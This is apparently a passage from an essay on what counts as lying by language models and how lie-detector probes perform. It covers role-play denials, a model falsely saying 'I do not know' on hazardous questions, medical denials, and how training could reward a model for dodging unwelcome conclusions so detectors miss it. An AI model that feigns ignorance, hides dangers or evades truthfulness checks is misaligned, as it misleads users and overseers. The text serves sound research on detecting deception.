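The same weights produced both sets of denials. Anyone who credits the model with a belief it shows in any context has to call both sets lies, but under the contextual standard the denials to free users can count as honest. The probe found nothing in those denials, and this supports the contextual standard because the same probe worked well on the model's denials to business customers. Without such a contrast, finding nothing is usually weak evidence, because the probe may have missed something.

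von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, choose a different reference point. In their view, a model lies whenever it contradicts what its usual assistant character consistently says without an incentive to lie, even if it is playing someone who believes otherwise. They argue that a false statement can harm users whatever the model's internal reason for making it. On their definition, a model that plays a flat-earther and calls the Earth flat is lying. This is a useful target for a tool that warns users about falsehoods, but it stretches the word "lie" to cover acting.

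Researchers tested eight probes on nearly 9,000 answers, half of them from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers both appeared under the same character's instructions. Some had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, or how probable its wording was.

Lies are even harder to detect when an honest statement would use the same words. Suppose the model had told the Ordex user, "I don't know whether they are safe together." This would be a lie if it had judged the combination dangerous, and honest if it hadn't made the connection. If the model believes whatever its beliefs jointly entail, it would be a lie in both cases. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied denials of this kind. On a set of questions about hazardous subjects, Llama 3.3 70B replied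 "I do not know the answer" 78 times when it did know and 112 times when it didn't.

Researchers compared four models' activations on questions the models could answer with their activations on questions nobody could answer, and put the same scripted denial after every question. The difference helped separate lies from identical honest denials on two of the models and narrowly on a third. The researchers also tested six detectors on a wider set of lies, with each detector set to flag no more than 1 percent of the honest answers. None caught even half of the lies on any model.

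### When a model should have known

Closure under obvious inference counts a model as lying even when it never made the connection. This is unfair to the model, if fairness to models matters, and it misleads developers about what to fix. A model that fails to combine two facts needs better reasoning or a tool that looks up interactions. If it instead knows about the danger and hides it, it needs different training, and developers should trust the rest of what it says less.

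Rejecting closure, the principle that a model believes what its separate beliefs jointly entail, also has a drawback, because it excuses a model that avoids connecting its beliefs. Training could encourage this avoidance. Suppose users reward reassuring answers, and developers penalise a false statement only when a detector finds that the model believed the opposite. A model that never draws unwelcome conclusions would get the reward and avoid the penalty, so training would favour the habit even if the model never planned it.

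*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes a standard that avoids part of this dilemma. Under it, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard covers ordinary lies as well as careless errors, and an assessor can apply it without working out what the system believed or intended.

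All 1,000 statements in the example are negligent if a competent medical assistant could have combined the premises. The developers can report the number of negligent statements alongside a lie rate of 45 or 60 percent. This counts the model's access to the premises against it without classing every missed inference as a lie. Assessors still have to judge which inferences were feasible, and they should do so by the standards of the model's job, not by what is obvious to the model.

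A model that suspects the danger and avoids finding out is guilty of more than negligence. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if she believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The law could therefore treat the company as if it had known about the patent.

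Both conditions can be tested in a model. Suppose a medical assistant has a tool for checking interactions, and uses it in 95 percent of neutral conversations but only 40 percent of those in which the user badly wants a Velarin. Researchers can test whether an equally long message about the weather has the same effect, which would suggest distraction. They can also copy the conversation just before the point where the model would use the tool, and ask one copy how likely an interaction is. If its estimate is 80 percent, and only messages that plead for reassurance reduce the checking, the charge of wilful blindness is plausible. With an estimate of 2 percent, the model was at most careless. Even in the first case, the model may not have believed *r*, so reporting the avoidance separately is clearer than calling it a lie.

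Knowledge can also be divided within a company, where one employee may know *p* and another *q*. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. The bank had a legal duty to report such withdrawals and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, even if each knew only part of the reporting rule. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't escape their duties by doing so.

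Even with the employees' knowledge pooled, the jury could convict only if it found that the bank had acted wilfully, either because an employee had deliberately failed to file a report or because the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. Later courts have been reluctant to use pooled knowledge to prove fraud. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a federal appeals court considered the state of mind of the officials responsible for a statement rather than everything the company's staff knew. In a 2010 case against Science Applications International Corporation, another appeals court rejected an instruction that let jurors add together what different employees knew to find that the company had knowingly made false claims.

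The distinction between failing in a duty and deceiving someone suits language models well. We can reasonably pool what the model affirmed in all three conversations when deciding whether a medical service failed the Ordex user, since the developer chooses whether the system checks interactions and whether information passes between conversations. But we should judge whether the reply was a lie by the information the model had when it wrote it. If the Ordex warning was in a document pasted into a different conversation, the model couldn't have lied by ignoring it, though the developer may still have been negligent in offering medical advice without a way to look up such warnings.
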